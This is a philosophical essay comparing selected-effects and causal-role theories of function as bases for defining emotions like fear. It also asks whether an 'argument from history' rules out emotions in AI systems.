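# Selected-effects and causal-role functions in the definition of emotion

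## What does it mean to say that an emotion has a function?

Many modern definitions of emotion appeal to function. Fear, for example, might be defined as the state whose function is to get an animal away from danger. The word "function" has two meanings here. A trait's *selected-effects function* is the effect that explains why past natural selection favoured or kept the trait. A part's *causal-role function* is what the part now contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever its history. Human fear usually has the same function in both senses. But something that acts afraid without the right evolutionary history can have a state with the causal-role function of fear and not the selected-effects function. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be an example, since they were built and trained by engineers rather than shaped by natural selection.

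### One frightened hiker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates six components of fear using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous. Her heart rate and blood pressure rise. She has an unpleasant feeling. Her eyelids lift, her jaw drops and her lips stretch sideways. She has a tendency to flee, which she may or may not act on. Her attention shifts to the bear.

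Each component of an emotion can have its own function. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020), the faster heartbeat and breathing in fear serve to increase the supply of oxygen. But this describes the function of only one part of fear, and a definition needs to cover the whole emotion. Theorists have therefore had to decide which components are essential to an emotion and which merely tend to accompany it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz named this question the "problem of parts".

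Three traditions disagree about what an emotion is. In the feeling tradition, it is a conscious experience. William James, the tradition's best-known modern figure, held that when a hiker meets a bear, her fear is her awareness of her own bodily responses, so she is afraid because she trembles. In the evaluative tradition, fearing the bear is, or at least involves, judging or perceiving it as dangerous. This explains why she can justify her fear by pointing to the bear, whereas nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. The motivational tradition emphasizes her urge to get away and the way it interrupts whatever else she was doing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on emotion collects the standard objections to all three. Against the feeling tradition, a feeling of bodily change seems to be about the body, or about nothing, while the fear is about the bear. Against the evaluative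 tradition, people go on fearing things that they judge harmless. Against the motivational tradition, grief tends to reduce the readiness to act instead of directing it.

A functional definition picks out an emotion by the job it does and leaves open which components do that job. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, for example, belongs to the motivational tradition and treats fear as a control state that gives priority to avoidance. In his view, the state is fear because it has the function of causing avoidance in the presence of danger, and a person need not feel it. Which states count as fear therefore depends on what "has the function" means.

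### Why pumping is the heart's function and noise is not

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hardly anyone would call the noise its function. *Function and Teleology* compares two quite different explanations of why the noise doesn't count.

A trait's selected-effects function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function in this sense is to pump blood, because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped blood, and this helps to explain why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but selection did not favour them for it, so the noise does not help to explain why hearts exist.

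The other explanation concerns what the heart does as part of the body. The body can deliver oxygen and nutrients to its tissues, and explaining how requires mentioning that the heart pumps, but not that it makes noise. Pumping is therefore the heart's causal-role function. Unlike the backward-looking explanation, this one requires someone to choose the *analysed capacity*, the ability of the whole system that needs explaining. The function can change with that choice. If the question is how a doctor with a stethoscope can detect a faulty valve, the noise contributes a great deal.

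The two notions also treat failure differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) describes a heart with a hole in its dividing wall, which may not circulate enough blood to sustain life. On the selected-effects notion, this heart still has the function of pumping because of its history, and it is failing at it. If function is only present contribution, the heart lacks that function. The philosopher Robert Cummins, whose 1975 analysis is the usual starting point for causal roles, accepted that result. Philosophers have since developed both notions into formal theories with many more qualifications than this example shows.

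The same distinction applies to fear. Its selected-effects function is whatever past fear did that led selection to keep it, presumably getting ancestral animals away from predators and other threats. Identifying this function requires facts, or good guesses, about ancestral populations. Fear's causal-role function is what it contributes to an individual's present capacity to protect herself. When a hiker meets a bear, fear fixes her attention on the bear, displaces other plans and makes retreat more likely. We can identify this function by studying the hiker. Fear may also make her voice shake and spoil her appetite, but these seem to be side effects on either notion, like the thumping of the heart, unless a shaky voice turns out to summon help.

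Suppose the fear is so strong that she can neither run nor think. On a selected-effects account, her fear still has the function of protecting her, but is failing to perform it. If functions are only causal roles, then her fear contributes nothing to her protection in this episode. An emotion can also have a present role with no obvious history. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) discuss groups that face a common threat. The group's attention narrows to the threat, its decisions speed up, and the changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross count this as collective fear with "genuine emotional properties", although no single body contains it. They base this entirely on how the group now works, without considering whether selection ever favoured groups for being afraid.

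### Recording the word or revising it

To decide which notion of function belongs in the definition of emotion, it helps to know what the definition is for. In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Definitions of Emotion*, Widen and Russell (2010) distinguish a descriptive definition, which captures how ordinary people use a word, from a prescriptive one, which sets out how scientists should use it in their theories. The two can differ greatly. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, but later adopted the zoologists' classification. In ancient physics the concept of force centred on the feeling of muscular strain, and modern physics kept the word but gave it a very different meaning. Astronomers studied constellations for centuries and then stopped using the concept. Widen and Russell suspect that scientists may likewise stop using the concept of emotion. They cite a survey by the psychologist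 Carroll Izard in which 26 scientists were divided over whether to abandon the concept, but on average leaned towards abandoning it.

In *Demystifying Emotions*, the psychologist Agnes Moors says that a prescriptive definition has to trade off overlap with the everyday category against grouping things that are alike in some underlying way, so that discoveries about some members apply to the rest. The category "jade" fails to meet the second aim because it covers two different minerals. Moors says the underlying likeness could be a shared constitution, causal mechanism or function. She also notes that a scientific definition can include a cause, such as the definition of sunburn as inflammation of the skin caused by overexposure to the sun.

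An emotion might be defined by its history, as sunburn is, or by its present structure, as water is. An inflammation that matched sunburn cell for cell but was caused by a chemical would not be sunburn, even if it hurt as much and needed the same treatment. A glass of H2O is water whether it came from a river or a laboratory. If fear is like sunburn, a state without the right history is not fear, whatever it does. If fear is more like water, its causal organisation makes it fear, as a chemical formula makes something water, and its history explains only how it came about.

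Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether emotions are defined by their evolutionary history or by what they do now. People called each other afraid long before anybody had heard of natural selection, but they may have been talking about an evolved state without knowing what made it one, just as they talked about water before they knew its chemistry. Scientific usage is harder to judge because scientists in different fields use the word for different purposes. A biologist asking why mammals have fear at all has reason to group states by their evolutionary past, while a neuroscientist asking why a particular animal froze has reason to group them by what they do. An AI system could therefore have emotions under one useful definition and lack them under another, even if everyone agreed on the facts about the system.

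### The argument from history

The selected-effects notion, put into the definition of emotion, yields a short argument about machines:

1. What makes a state an emotion is its function.
2. Only evolutionary selection gives a state a function.
3. Evolutionary selection did not shape AI systems.
4. So AI systems have no emotions.

If this three-line argument works, its conclusion is strong: it applies to every AI system, however the system behaves and whatever goes on inside it, and no experiment on the system could overturn it.

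Different writers have supplied parts of this argument. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse describes emotions as special states that natural selection shaped, and that give an advantage in the kinds of situation where they did so over evolutionary time. He contrasts organisms with machines, which serve a designer's purposes. This comes close to premises 1 and 2 together. But Nesse is criticizing other emotion researchers for treating the mind as if someone had designed it, and he would resist a version of premise 1 on which each emotion has one function of its own. He expects each emotion to have many functions, and the boundaries between emotions to be blurred. The philosopher Oisin Deery, who is not writing about emotion, states premise 3 almost word for word in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, and uses it to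 argue that present AI cannot be intelligent in the way that evolved species are.

Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, comes nearest to the whole argument, claiming that without genes and biological bodies artificial affect is "affect in name only". One of Moss's targets is Kismet, a social robot for which the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks proposed an artificial disgust that signals the rejection of an unwanted stimulus. Breazeal and Brooks deny that such emotions are fake, because they serve a practical purpose for the robot that mirrors the purpose of emotions in animals. Moss answers that disgust evolved to keep humans from swallowing toxins. Both statements can be true, because Breazeal and Brooks are describing a causal role and Moss a selected effect. On this point they disagree mainly about which of the two makes something disgust.

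Moss also raises objections that don't depend on history: human emotion relies on hormones, neurotransmitters and particular brain structures, and a functional definition of a single emotion leaves out much of what the emotion does, including its social role. Someone who defines emotions by causal role can accept much of this and reply that a robot would need to reproduce more of what human emotion does.

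The same ambiguity is a problem for the argument, which is valid only if "function" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is attractive if "function" means causal role, but premise 2 is then false, since a piston has a causal role in a car and never evolved. If "function" means selected effect, premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but premise 1 becomes a bold claim that needs its own defence.

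Whether that defence is available depends on what theorists who define emotions by function mean by "function". It also depends on whether learning why fear evolved tells us what fear is, or whether we could identify fear from features observable now. Grief is a test case, because it is plainly an emotion but may have no evolved function. Another test would be a fear that is right about its target but does not do what fear evolved to do, or the reverse, if such fears exist.

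Premise 2 is harder to defend for states whose link to evolution is missing or indirect. A person may learn to fear something that no ancestor met, and some emotions seem to exist only in certain cultures. The extreme case is an exact physical duplicate of the hiker that came into being by chance a moment ago. The argument applies to the duplicate just as it does to the AI systems, so anyone who accepts it must also say that the duplicate is not afraid when it meets the bear.

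Premise 3 depends on whether training counts as selection of the relevant kind, which is an open question. AI systems do not descend from animals that fled predators, but training does keep some internal states and discard others according to their effects. Refuting the argument would not show that any machine has emotions. That would require evidence that some system has states that play the right roles. Work on language models, such as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), already describes "functional emotions" without inferring subjective experience.

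### Leaving feeling out

The argument from history does not depend on whether a machine feels anything, though many people's first reason for denying that a machine has emotions would be that it feels nothing. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects that reason, arguing that certain emotions, including anger, depend on judgments that a sufficiently general AI could make. By contrast, *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* (2025) agrees with Freud that an emotion has to be conscious, and attributes some of the apparent evidence for unconscious emotions to confusing an emotion with the behaviour that goes with it. Adolphs, in *How Can We Study Emotion?*, holds that conscious experience is essential to the commonsense concept of emotion but should not be essential to the scientific one.

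One can study an emotion's function without settling how the emotion relates to feeling. Adolphs and Andler, in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018), start from central states that have causal connections to behaviour and to other cognitive states, and they set experience aside. One benefit they claim is that researchers can then study emotions in animals. The method works only if feeling sometimes varies separately from the other components of emotion, and it seems to. Nesse points to people who show other signs of an emotion but report no experience of it. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026) distinguishes emotion states from emotion experiences and discusses S.M., a patient who had lost the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, on both sides of her brain. She did not acquire fear through conditioning, and she handled snakes and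 spiders. These findings concern what her fear did or failed to do, and they hold whatever she felt.

Whether a state has an evolutionary history is also a separate question from whether it is felt. A state with a long evolutionary past might go unfelt, and the idea of a felt state doesn't imply that it has an evolutionary past. Someone who agrees with Freud can replace "emotion" with "the unfelt part of an emotion" throughout the argument, and premise 2 will be just as open to dispute.

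## How does past selection give a state its function?

The selected-effects notion grew out of an analysis that did not mention selection. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart's pumping meets both conditions, while its thumping fails the first. Wright needed the second condition to exclude cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding is how it gets there, not a result of its being there, and few people would call binding its function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea, even where the writers would deny it.

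Wright's analysis counts some effects as functions when they aren't. The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the best-known counterexamples in *Wright on functions* (1976). In one, a hose carrying chlorine gas springs a leak, and the scientist who would have mended it breathes the gas and passes out. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the gas is released because of the leak, but releasing gas isn't the leak's function. In another, a man's obesity keeps him from exercising, and he stays obese because he doesn't exercise, but preventing exercise isn't the function of his obesity.

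Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes a different objection to Wright, who refused to read "X is there because it does Z" as a claim about what earlier Xs did. She objects that he never explains how what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now. Her own definition, first given in a 1984 book, puts the cause in the past and allows a thing to get a function in two ways. It has a function directly if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and exists partly because they performed it. A heart meets this condition, but Boorse's leak does not, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. A thing can also derive a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has worn before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function and normally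 performs it by producing patterns that match the background.

Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defended a simpler formula for biology, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. She and Millikan disagree about what sort of definition this is. William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century without any idea of natural selection, so he can't have meant a selected effect. Millikan replies that she is trying to identify what functions turned out to be, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, and not to analyse anybody's concept. Neander thinks the theory can still work as conceptual analysis if the concept is that of modern biologists rather than Harvey's.

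Millikan's version is also broader than Neander's, covering words, customs, tools and learned behaviour as well as organs. Premise 2 of the argument from history, that only evolutionary selection gives a state a function, fits Neander's version much better. On Millikan's version, a can opener derives its function from its makers' purposes, so an engineered state might have a function too.

### Selection for freezing, selection of a slow heart

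A trait usually has many effects, and the theory needs a way to pick out the one that counts. Suppose that, when a predator appears, some animals in a population enter an alarm state that makes them freeze and also slows their hearts. In others the heart slows but the animal keeps moving, and the rest show neither response. In an invented population with 100 animals of each kind, a season of predators has these results:

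| Kind of animal | At the start | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response | 100 | 80 |
| Slow heart only | 100 | 80 |
| Freezing and slow heart | 100 | 90 |

The share of animals that freeze has risen from a third to 36 per cent, and the share whose hearts slow from 67 to 68 per cent. If the survivors breed at equal rates, offspring take after their parents and every generation meets the same dangers, then after 20 generations about 84 per cent of the animals will freeze and about 92 per cent will have hearts that slow. Someone who looked only at which traits had spread would credit both with a function.

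But among the animals that keep moving, a slow heart makes no difference to survival, since 80 survive with it and 80 without. The slow heart spread only because it came along with freezing, which raised survival from 80 to 90. In terms the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced in 1984, there was selection *of* slow hearts but selection *for* freezing. The alarm state therefore has the function of keeping the animal still, and the slow heart is a byproduct.

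A careful biologist would also want data on a fourth kind of animal, one that freezes while its heart beats normally. If 90 of those also survived, the slow heart would make no difference to survival. If only 85 did, the slow heart would be helping somehow, perhaps by making the animal quieter, and selection would have favored it too. Nobody has such figures for the ancestors of humans, and some of the variants may never have existed. Claims about the selected-effects function of fear are therefore inferences, usually from other species and from how well fear suits the function proposed for it.

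Another question is which effect in a chain counts as the function. An alarm state keeps a mouse still, which makes a predator less likely to notice it, which helps it survive and breed. *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* argues that only the nearest effect, here keeping still, is strictly a function, and that the later ones are benefits that normally follow. On that view, the alarm state has performed its function if it keeps the mouse still, even if a cat finds the mouse by smell.

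### Panic in a supermarket queue

People often cite a trait's function to explain why the trait exists. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of the zebra's stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. Stripes deterred flies from earlier zebras, which then left more offspring than plainer ones, and this helps explain why there are striped zebras now. Because the explanation refers to the effects of earlier zebras' stripes, it doesn't require an effect to bring about its own cause. In Garson's view, it does not explain why a particular zebra has stripes, which depends on that zebra's own inheritance and development. Similarly, selection could explain why humans are capable of fear without explaining why a particular hiker is.

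More importantly, the selected-effects account explains malfunction, because it allows a trait to have a function that it cannot perform, like the heart with a hole in it. Suppose selection favoured panic because it drove ancestral humans out of places where they were about to be trapped. A man who now panics in every supermarket queue has a panic system with that same function, but it is failing because it goes off whether or not there is anything to escape. One false alarm would not show that the system is failing. Missing a real threat can kill an animal, while a needless escape wastes only some effort, so selection may well have favoured a system that often goes off for nothing.

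A trait's function does not depend on what anyone thinks of the trait. Garson suggests that male jealousy may have the function of making males wary of a partner's infidelity. If it does, it has that function because of how jealousy evolved, and finding jealousy useless or ugly does not show that it malfunctions.

Millikan argues that a thing's function depends on its history, because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener. Its resemblance to working can openers isn't enough to make it one, since a piece of driftwood can resemble an oar without being an oar. Nor is a function simply what things of a kind usually do, since attracting a mate can be the function of a mating display even if most displays fail.

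Millikan gives a strong argument against defining functions only by what a trait can do at present. Such a definition might say that a frightened mouse tends to escape "under normal conditions", but it must then specify which conditions are normal. If they are the average conditions for mice, and someone throws every mouse except one called Amos into outer space, then the normal condition for Amos becomes a vacuum, in which his main disposition is to explode. Millikan thinks the relevant conditions are those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them to survive, so the definition has to refer to history. She accepts that, on her view, if an exact duplicate of a person formed by chance, it would have no functions, and so nothing in it could malfunction.

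### How recent must the selection be?

If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, the trait could never lose it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, point out that ostrich wings would still have the function of flight, and the useless eyes of certain cavefish would still have the function of sight. Goosebumps, an example closer to emotion, would still have the function of making a frightened human look bigger. Raised hair does this for mammals with thick fur, but humans just get bumpy skin.

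The usual account, which Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994, is that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it. Ostriches use their wings for balance and display. If selection has recently maintained the wings for those uses, then those are their functions, and flight no longer is. Goosebumps may no longer have a function. Feathers probably spread at first because they kept dinosaurs warm and only later because they helped with flight, so their function has changed.

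The philosopher Paul Griffiths defined "recently" more precisely as within a period long enough for the trait to have begun to degenerate if it had contributed nothing to fitness. By that measure, the human fear of snakes still has its function after a few centuries of city life.

This restriction has an odd consequence in a definition of emotion. Suppose a population has lived for a very long time on an island without snakes, but by luck its fear of snakes has not faded. By Griffiths's measure the fear has lost its function, although the islanders would still run from a snake as their ancestors did. If the state counted as fear because it had that function, the islanders have stopped fearing snakes without changing in any way. A theorist could avoid this by giving fear a more general function, such as escaping danger, which selection has presumably maintained everywhere.

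### Selection without reproduction

Millikan and Neander tie functions to things that reproduce or get copied. Garson considers this restriction arbitrary. Neurons in the hippocampus have no offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and keep the piercing cry for that reason. On Garson's generalized theory, an activity is a trait's function if it caused the trait either to reproduce more or to last longer than its rivals in a population. His main argument is that philosophers accept the traditional theory because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and that differential retention explains both just as well.

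A trait can then acquire functions that conflict. The brain's reward system may have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and may also acquire, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine, which interferes with the first. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg treats such conflicts as a defect in the theory. Garson replies that the traditional theory also allows these conflicts, because selection among individuals can favour a trait that selection among groups works against.

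A more serious objection is that the theory assigns functions too liberally. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Boorse's leak also persists because of what it does. Garson therefore requires a population, which he first defined as a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, as scattered rocks do not. Neander then described a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, not only its neighbours. Peter Schulte replied with the example of a rockfall, and Brandon Conley with a rock tumbler, in which any rock can hit any other.

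Garson now concedes that these cases defeat his earlier definition. His amended definition requires members of a population to affect each other through their use of a shared resource, so that one member's use helps or hinders another's. Rocks in a tumbler don't qualify, because they damage each other without using anything up. Developing neurons do seem to qualify, because they compete for limited supplies of the chemicals that keep them alive.

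The amendment handles the rocks, but other cases look harder. Garson cites two that critics have used against the traditional theory. In one, clay crystals undergo a form of natural selection. In the other, a machine duplicates whichever ball bearings fall into its gaps, and smooth ones fall in more often. Both cases seem to involve a common resource, because crystals growing in the same water draw on the same dissolved minerals, and a bearing that fills a gap keeps others out of it. Yet neither crystals nor bearings have functions in the relevant sense.

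Critics have also attacked the notion of a population. Bourrat (2021) objects that biologists use several such notions and that Garson's choice among them is arbitrary. Garson answers that his notion picks out groups that exist independently of what anyone thinks, whereas "the wolves of Idaho" depends on where people drew the state's border. He also requires the members of a population to be of the same type, so that organisms don't acquire functions merely by competing with other species. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this requirement fails.

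The generalization may not be necessary. Conley and Roloff argue in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's derived functions already cover traits that arise within one lifetime. If natural selection favoured a brain mechanism because it preserves useful connections between neurons, then those connections derive their functions from the mechanism. The two theories will often agree about human emotions, since a learned fear could have a function on either. They may disagree where no evolved mechanism does the selecting, as perhaps when a machine is trained.

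### Does the account mistake effects for causes?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject all selected-effects theories. Some of their objections concern which effects count as functions. Hearts are reliably red as well as reliably able to pump, and people inherit differences in ear shape that don't affect hearing. If inheritance alone conferred a function, being red would be a function of the heart. García-Valdecasas and Deacon acknowledge that this objection applies only to what the philosopher David Buller called the "bare" version of the theory, on which a trait need only be a copy of earlier items with the same effect. The "strong" version requires selection for the effect, so it excludes the heart's colour, just as it excludes the slow heart of the freezing animals.

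They also mention runners-up, such as the primitive eyes that better eyes replaced. Those eyes surely had a function even though selection later eliminated them. A selected-effects theorist can agree, because earlier selection had favoured the primitive eyes over something worse.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon's deeper objection is that natural selection does no physical work but only filters traits. Organisms do the work, as when hearts spend energy pumping blood and parents produce the surplus offspring that selection requires. They conclude that functions are causes that selection presupposes, not effects that it creates. They add that the selected-effects account leads to a regress. On that account, a heart has its function because earlier hearts pumped successfully, and those hearts had theirs because of still earlier ones, so the account never explains where the function first came from.

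The best reply distinguishes having an effect from having a function. The account requires only that earlier hearts pumped, not that pumping was already their function. The first animal that froze at the sight of a predator may have survived by accident. Its stillness caused its survival but had no function yet. Stillness acquired a function in its descendants, once selection had favoured it. *Selection is Inescapable* defends the related claim that if a mutation suddenly produces a useful new trait, there is nothing the trait is supposed to do, and its benefits are accidental.

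The reply also allows that what organisms do affects selection. Selection for freezing means that freezing made a physical difference to which animals survived. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* discusses an older form of the worry, Cummins's objection that what a heart does can't explain why the heart is there, because it does nothing until it is there. Although this is true of any single heart, the pumping of earlier hearts kept earlier animals alive to breed, and so helped to cause the hearts that exist today.

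The objection is partly right, because a heart's selected-effects function does not help it to pump now. Muscle and electrical signals do that. Similarly, selection favoured fear because it got animals away from danger, but that doesn't explain how fear moves the hiker's legs. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would define function by the work an organism does from moment to moment to hold off its own decay, and they note how close this comes to Cummins's analysis. But a heart that has stopped does no such work, so they need another way to explain why it is still supposed to pump.

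## How can a state have a function without a history?

Selected-effects theorists use functions to explain why traits exist. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that this makes sense for artefacts, which somebody put there for a reason, but not for hearts. In his view, scientists cite functions to explain what a larger system can do. He compares this to explaining how an assembly line makes a product by listing what each worker does and in what order. A worker can do many things, but her function on the line is whatever the explanation mentions, regardless of how she got the job. If the line makes two products, one of her tasks may matter to the first and not to the second.

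### Cummins's definition

The definition has five variables. The function of x in s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if:

1. x can φ in s, and
2. A appropriately and adequately explains s's capacity to ψ, partly by citing x's capacity to φ in s.

Here x is a part and s is the system that contains it. φ is something the part does, ψ is the analysed capacity, which is something the whole system can do, and A is the explanation that connects the two. In the usual example, x is the heart, s is the circulatory system, φ is pumping, ψ is delivering oxygen and nutrients to the tissues, and A is the standard physiological account of how that happens. A has to be a good explanation, so a mistaken theory of circulation wouldn't give the heart a function.

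Suppose a woman has had a phobia of dogs since one bit her as a child. When she meets a dog or a bear, activity in her amygdala helps set off an alarm response in which her heart speeds up, her attention fixes on the animal and she gets ready to run. This account is simplified, since many other brain areas take part and neuroscientists disagree about how much the amygdala contributes.

A biologist might ask how a woman is able to escape predators such as a bear. Her eyes and ears supply information about the bear, her amygdala responds to it as a threat, and her brainstem and muscles carry out the escape. Relative to this analysis, the function of the amygdala activity is to start her defences before the bear reaches her.

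A clinician might instead ask how her phobia has lasted thirty years. On a common explanation, the alarm makes being near a dog so unpleasant that she leaves. The relief of leaving makes her more likely to leave next time. She never stays long enough to learn that most dogs are harmless, so the next dog sets off the alarm again. Relative to this analysis, the function of the same activity is to make dogs unpleasant enough to avoid.

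| | Escaping predators | Sustaining a phobia |
|---|---|---|
| Part (x) | Amygdala activity | Amygdala activity |
| System (s) | The woman | The woman |
| Analysed capacity (ψ) | Getting away from dangerous animals | Staying afraid of dogs for decades |
| Function (φ) | Starting her defences in time | Making dogs unpleasant enough to avoid |

Cummins uses "capacity" to cover dispositions in general, so the term can apply to a disorder. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, applies the same kind of analysis to heart disease and high blood pressure. On the selected-effects account, by contrast, prolonging phobias is presumably not a function of the amygdala, because selection never favoured the amygdala for doing so.

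### Clouds, tumours and dirt in a pipe

Critics object that causal-role theories assign functions too easily. Millikan points out that clouds would have the function of making rain in the water cycle. A tumour's blood vessels would have the function of feeding the tumour, relative to its capacity to grow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives Griffiths's example of dirt stuck in a pipe that happens to work as a one-way valve. Fear would have functions just as easily, since a frightened waiter's trembling contributes to his capacity to spill soup.

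Cummins considered a case like this. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a general noise, and the heartbeat makes the noise throb. This may be true, but it hardly shows that the heart's function is to throb. Cummins replied that such an analysis has little point, because it explains a sound by citing other sounds. An analysis is worth more if the capacities of the parts are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and if the parts are organised in a complex way. By this standard, explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros is worth much more than explaining spilled soup by shaky hands. Cummins accepted that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line below which talk of functions becomes a mistake.

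His conditions exclude trivial functions but still allow unwelcome ones. To spread, a tumour recruits blood vessels, breaks down the tissue around it and evades immune cells. These simpler activities form a complex organisation, so an analysis of how cancer spreads easily meets the conditions. The analysis of the woman's phobia seems to meet them too.

Craver thinks Cummins said too little about what organisation is. He proposes limiting the analysis to mechanisms, in which parts act on one another to produce some regular change. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, but swapping the heart with a kidney would stop the blood circulating. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. Muscle cells shorten, making the heart contract, which helps circulate the blood. Stating a part's role means saying where, when and how it fits into the mechanism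 one level up.

Craver's requirement makes claims about causal roles easier to test. If the woman's amygdala became active only after she had started running, it could not have started her escape. Researchers can also remove or disable a part and see what the system can no longer do. But the requirement rules out little besides the gin example. The water cycle also seems to be a mechanism, because the sea, the clouds and the rivers are not interchangeable and water has to evaporate before it can rain.

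Amundson and Lauder (1994) reply differently in *Function Without Purpose*. They argue that since Millikan and Neander don't let odd-sounding examples from ordinary usage count against their own theories, such examples shouldn't count against causal roles either, which are part of scientific practice. An anatomist studying how a fish's jaw crushes things may find that one weak muscle moves a bone into position at the right moment in a complicated grinding motion. That is the muscle's function in crushing. The anatomist may have picked this jaw because the fish eats snails, but the finding doesn't depend on that, and it would still hold if the fish turned out to use its jaws for mating sounds as well.

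Anatomists could rarely do this work if they first had to establish what selection favoured. Amundson and Lauder cite Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl's experiments with models of early insects. Very short wings gave the models no aerodynamic advantage but helped them warm up. So insect wings may have spread at first because they kept insects warm, and nobody can tell at what size selection for flight took over. Wings are an unusually favourable case because physicists understand airflow well. The selective history of the amygdala is surely harder to reconstruct.

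Amundson and Lauder also claim that scientists don't give functional analyses of systems like the weather. This seems wrong, since climate scientists routinely study the role of clouds in cooling the Earth. But the defence of causal roles doesn't need the claim. "Clouds have a function in the water cycle" is true and harmless if it means only that clouds contribute to the cycle in a certain way. It sounds absurd because "function" usually suggests a purpose. Amundson and Lauder concede that causal roles provide no account of purpose. Someone who defines fear by its causal role should likewise concede that the definition describes what fear does for the woman without showing that this is fear's purpose.

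### Does the investigator decide who is afraid?

If a state's function depends on what someone wants to explain, defining emotions by their functions may seem to make emotions depend on that too. The woman might then count as afraid when the biologist explains her state but not when the clinician does.

A causal-role function is relative to the capacity investigators choose to analyse, but their choice doesn't determine what contributes to that capacity. The amygdala would have helped to keep the woman's phobia going even if no clinician had ever taken an interest in phobias. Once someone has stated the capacity, observation and experiment can show whether the amygdala contributes to it.

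Craver holds that functions depend on an investigator's perspective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that he must then say the same about the levels of a mechanism, because scientists use functions to decide what belongs to the mechanism. If so, someone who wants to explain the woman's phobia may also draw the boundaries of the system differently, perhaps including the husband who always crosses the road with her. The investigator would have to state that choice too, but making it still wouldn't let them choose the answer.

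A definition of fear can avoid the problem by naming the capacity. A theorist might define fear, roughly, as a state that contributes in a certain way to an animal's capacity to protect itself from danger. The biologist and the clinician could then agree that the woman is afraid and that her fear prolongs her phobia. The theorist still needs a reason for naming self-protection rather than another capacity to which fear can contribute, such as a government's capacity to keep its citizens obedient. The reason might come from what people mean by "fear" or from which grouping of states supports the most discoveries. It would also have to hold for anything else the definition covers, including language models.

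### A fear that fails

The other main objection concerns malfunction. Millikan argued that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. Cummins's definition rules this out by requiring that x can φ.

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies accepts the result and denies that natural traits ever malfunction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people describe a heart as malfunctioning because its resemblance to working hearts leads them to expect it to work too. Davies (2000) also argues, in *Malfunctions*, that appealing to history doesn't make malfunction possible. If past success defines the category of hearts, then a heart without the property behind that success isn't in the category, and so isn't failing at anything. A selected-effects theorist can reply that a defective heart belongs to the category because of its descent, whether or not it works.

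A causal-role theorist can say something similar about anatomy. Amundson and Lauder note that anatomists recognise malformed hearts by their tissue, their connections to other organs and their development in the embryo. Craver says that we can identify a broken kidney by its place in the torso and the blood vessels connected to it, and then assign it the role that kidneys generally play. Godfrey-Smith concludes that Cummins's framework allows for malfunction. A part malfunctions if it cannot do what other parts of its type do to give the system the capacity being analysed.

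This seems right about organs, but it is harder to apply to emotions. The hiker in the earlier example is so frightened that she can neither run nor think. On Godfrey-Smith's proposal, her fear malfunctions if it is of the same type as the fears that do protect people. But her fear isn't protecting her, so a protective role can't be what places it in that type. A theorist who identifies fear only by that role would have to say that she isn't afraid, which is surely false. Her state must count as fear on some other ground, perhaps because it resembles ordinary fear in its triggers, the brain activity involved or most of its other effects.

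The proposal also makes malfunction depend on what is common. If an infection left everyone's fear as paralysing as the hiker's, no working cases would remain for comparison, so the proposal would not count anyone's fear as malfunctioning, whereas the selected-effects account would still do so. The causal-role theorist could compare these fears with those people had before the infection, but the account would then depend partly on history.

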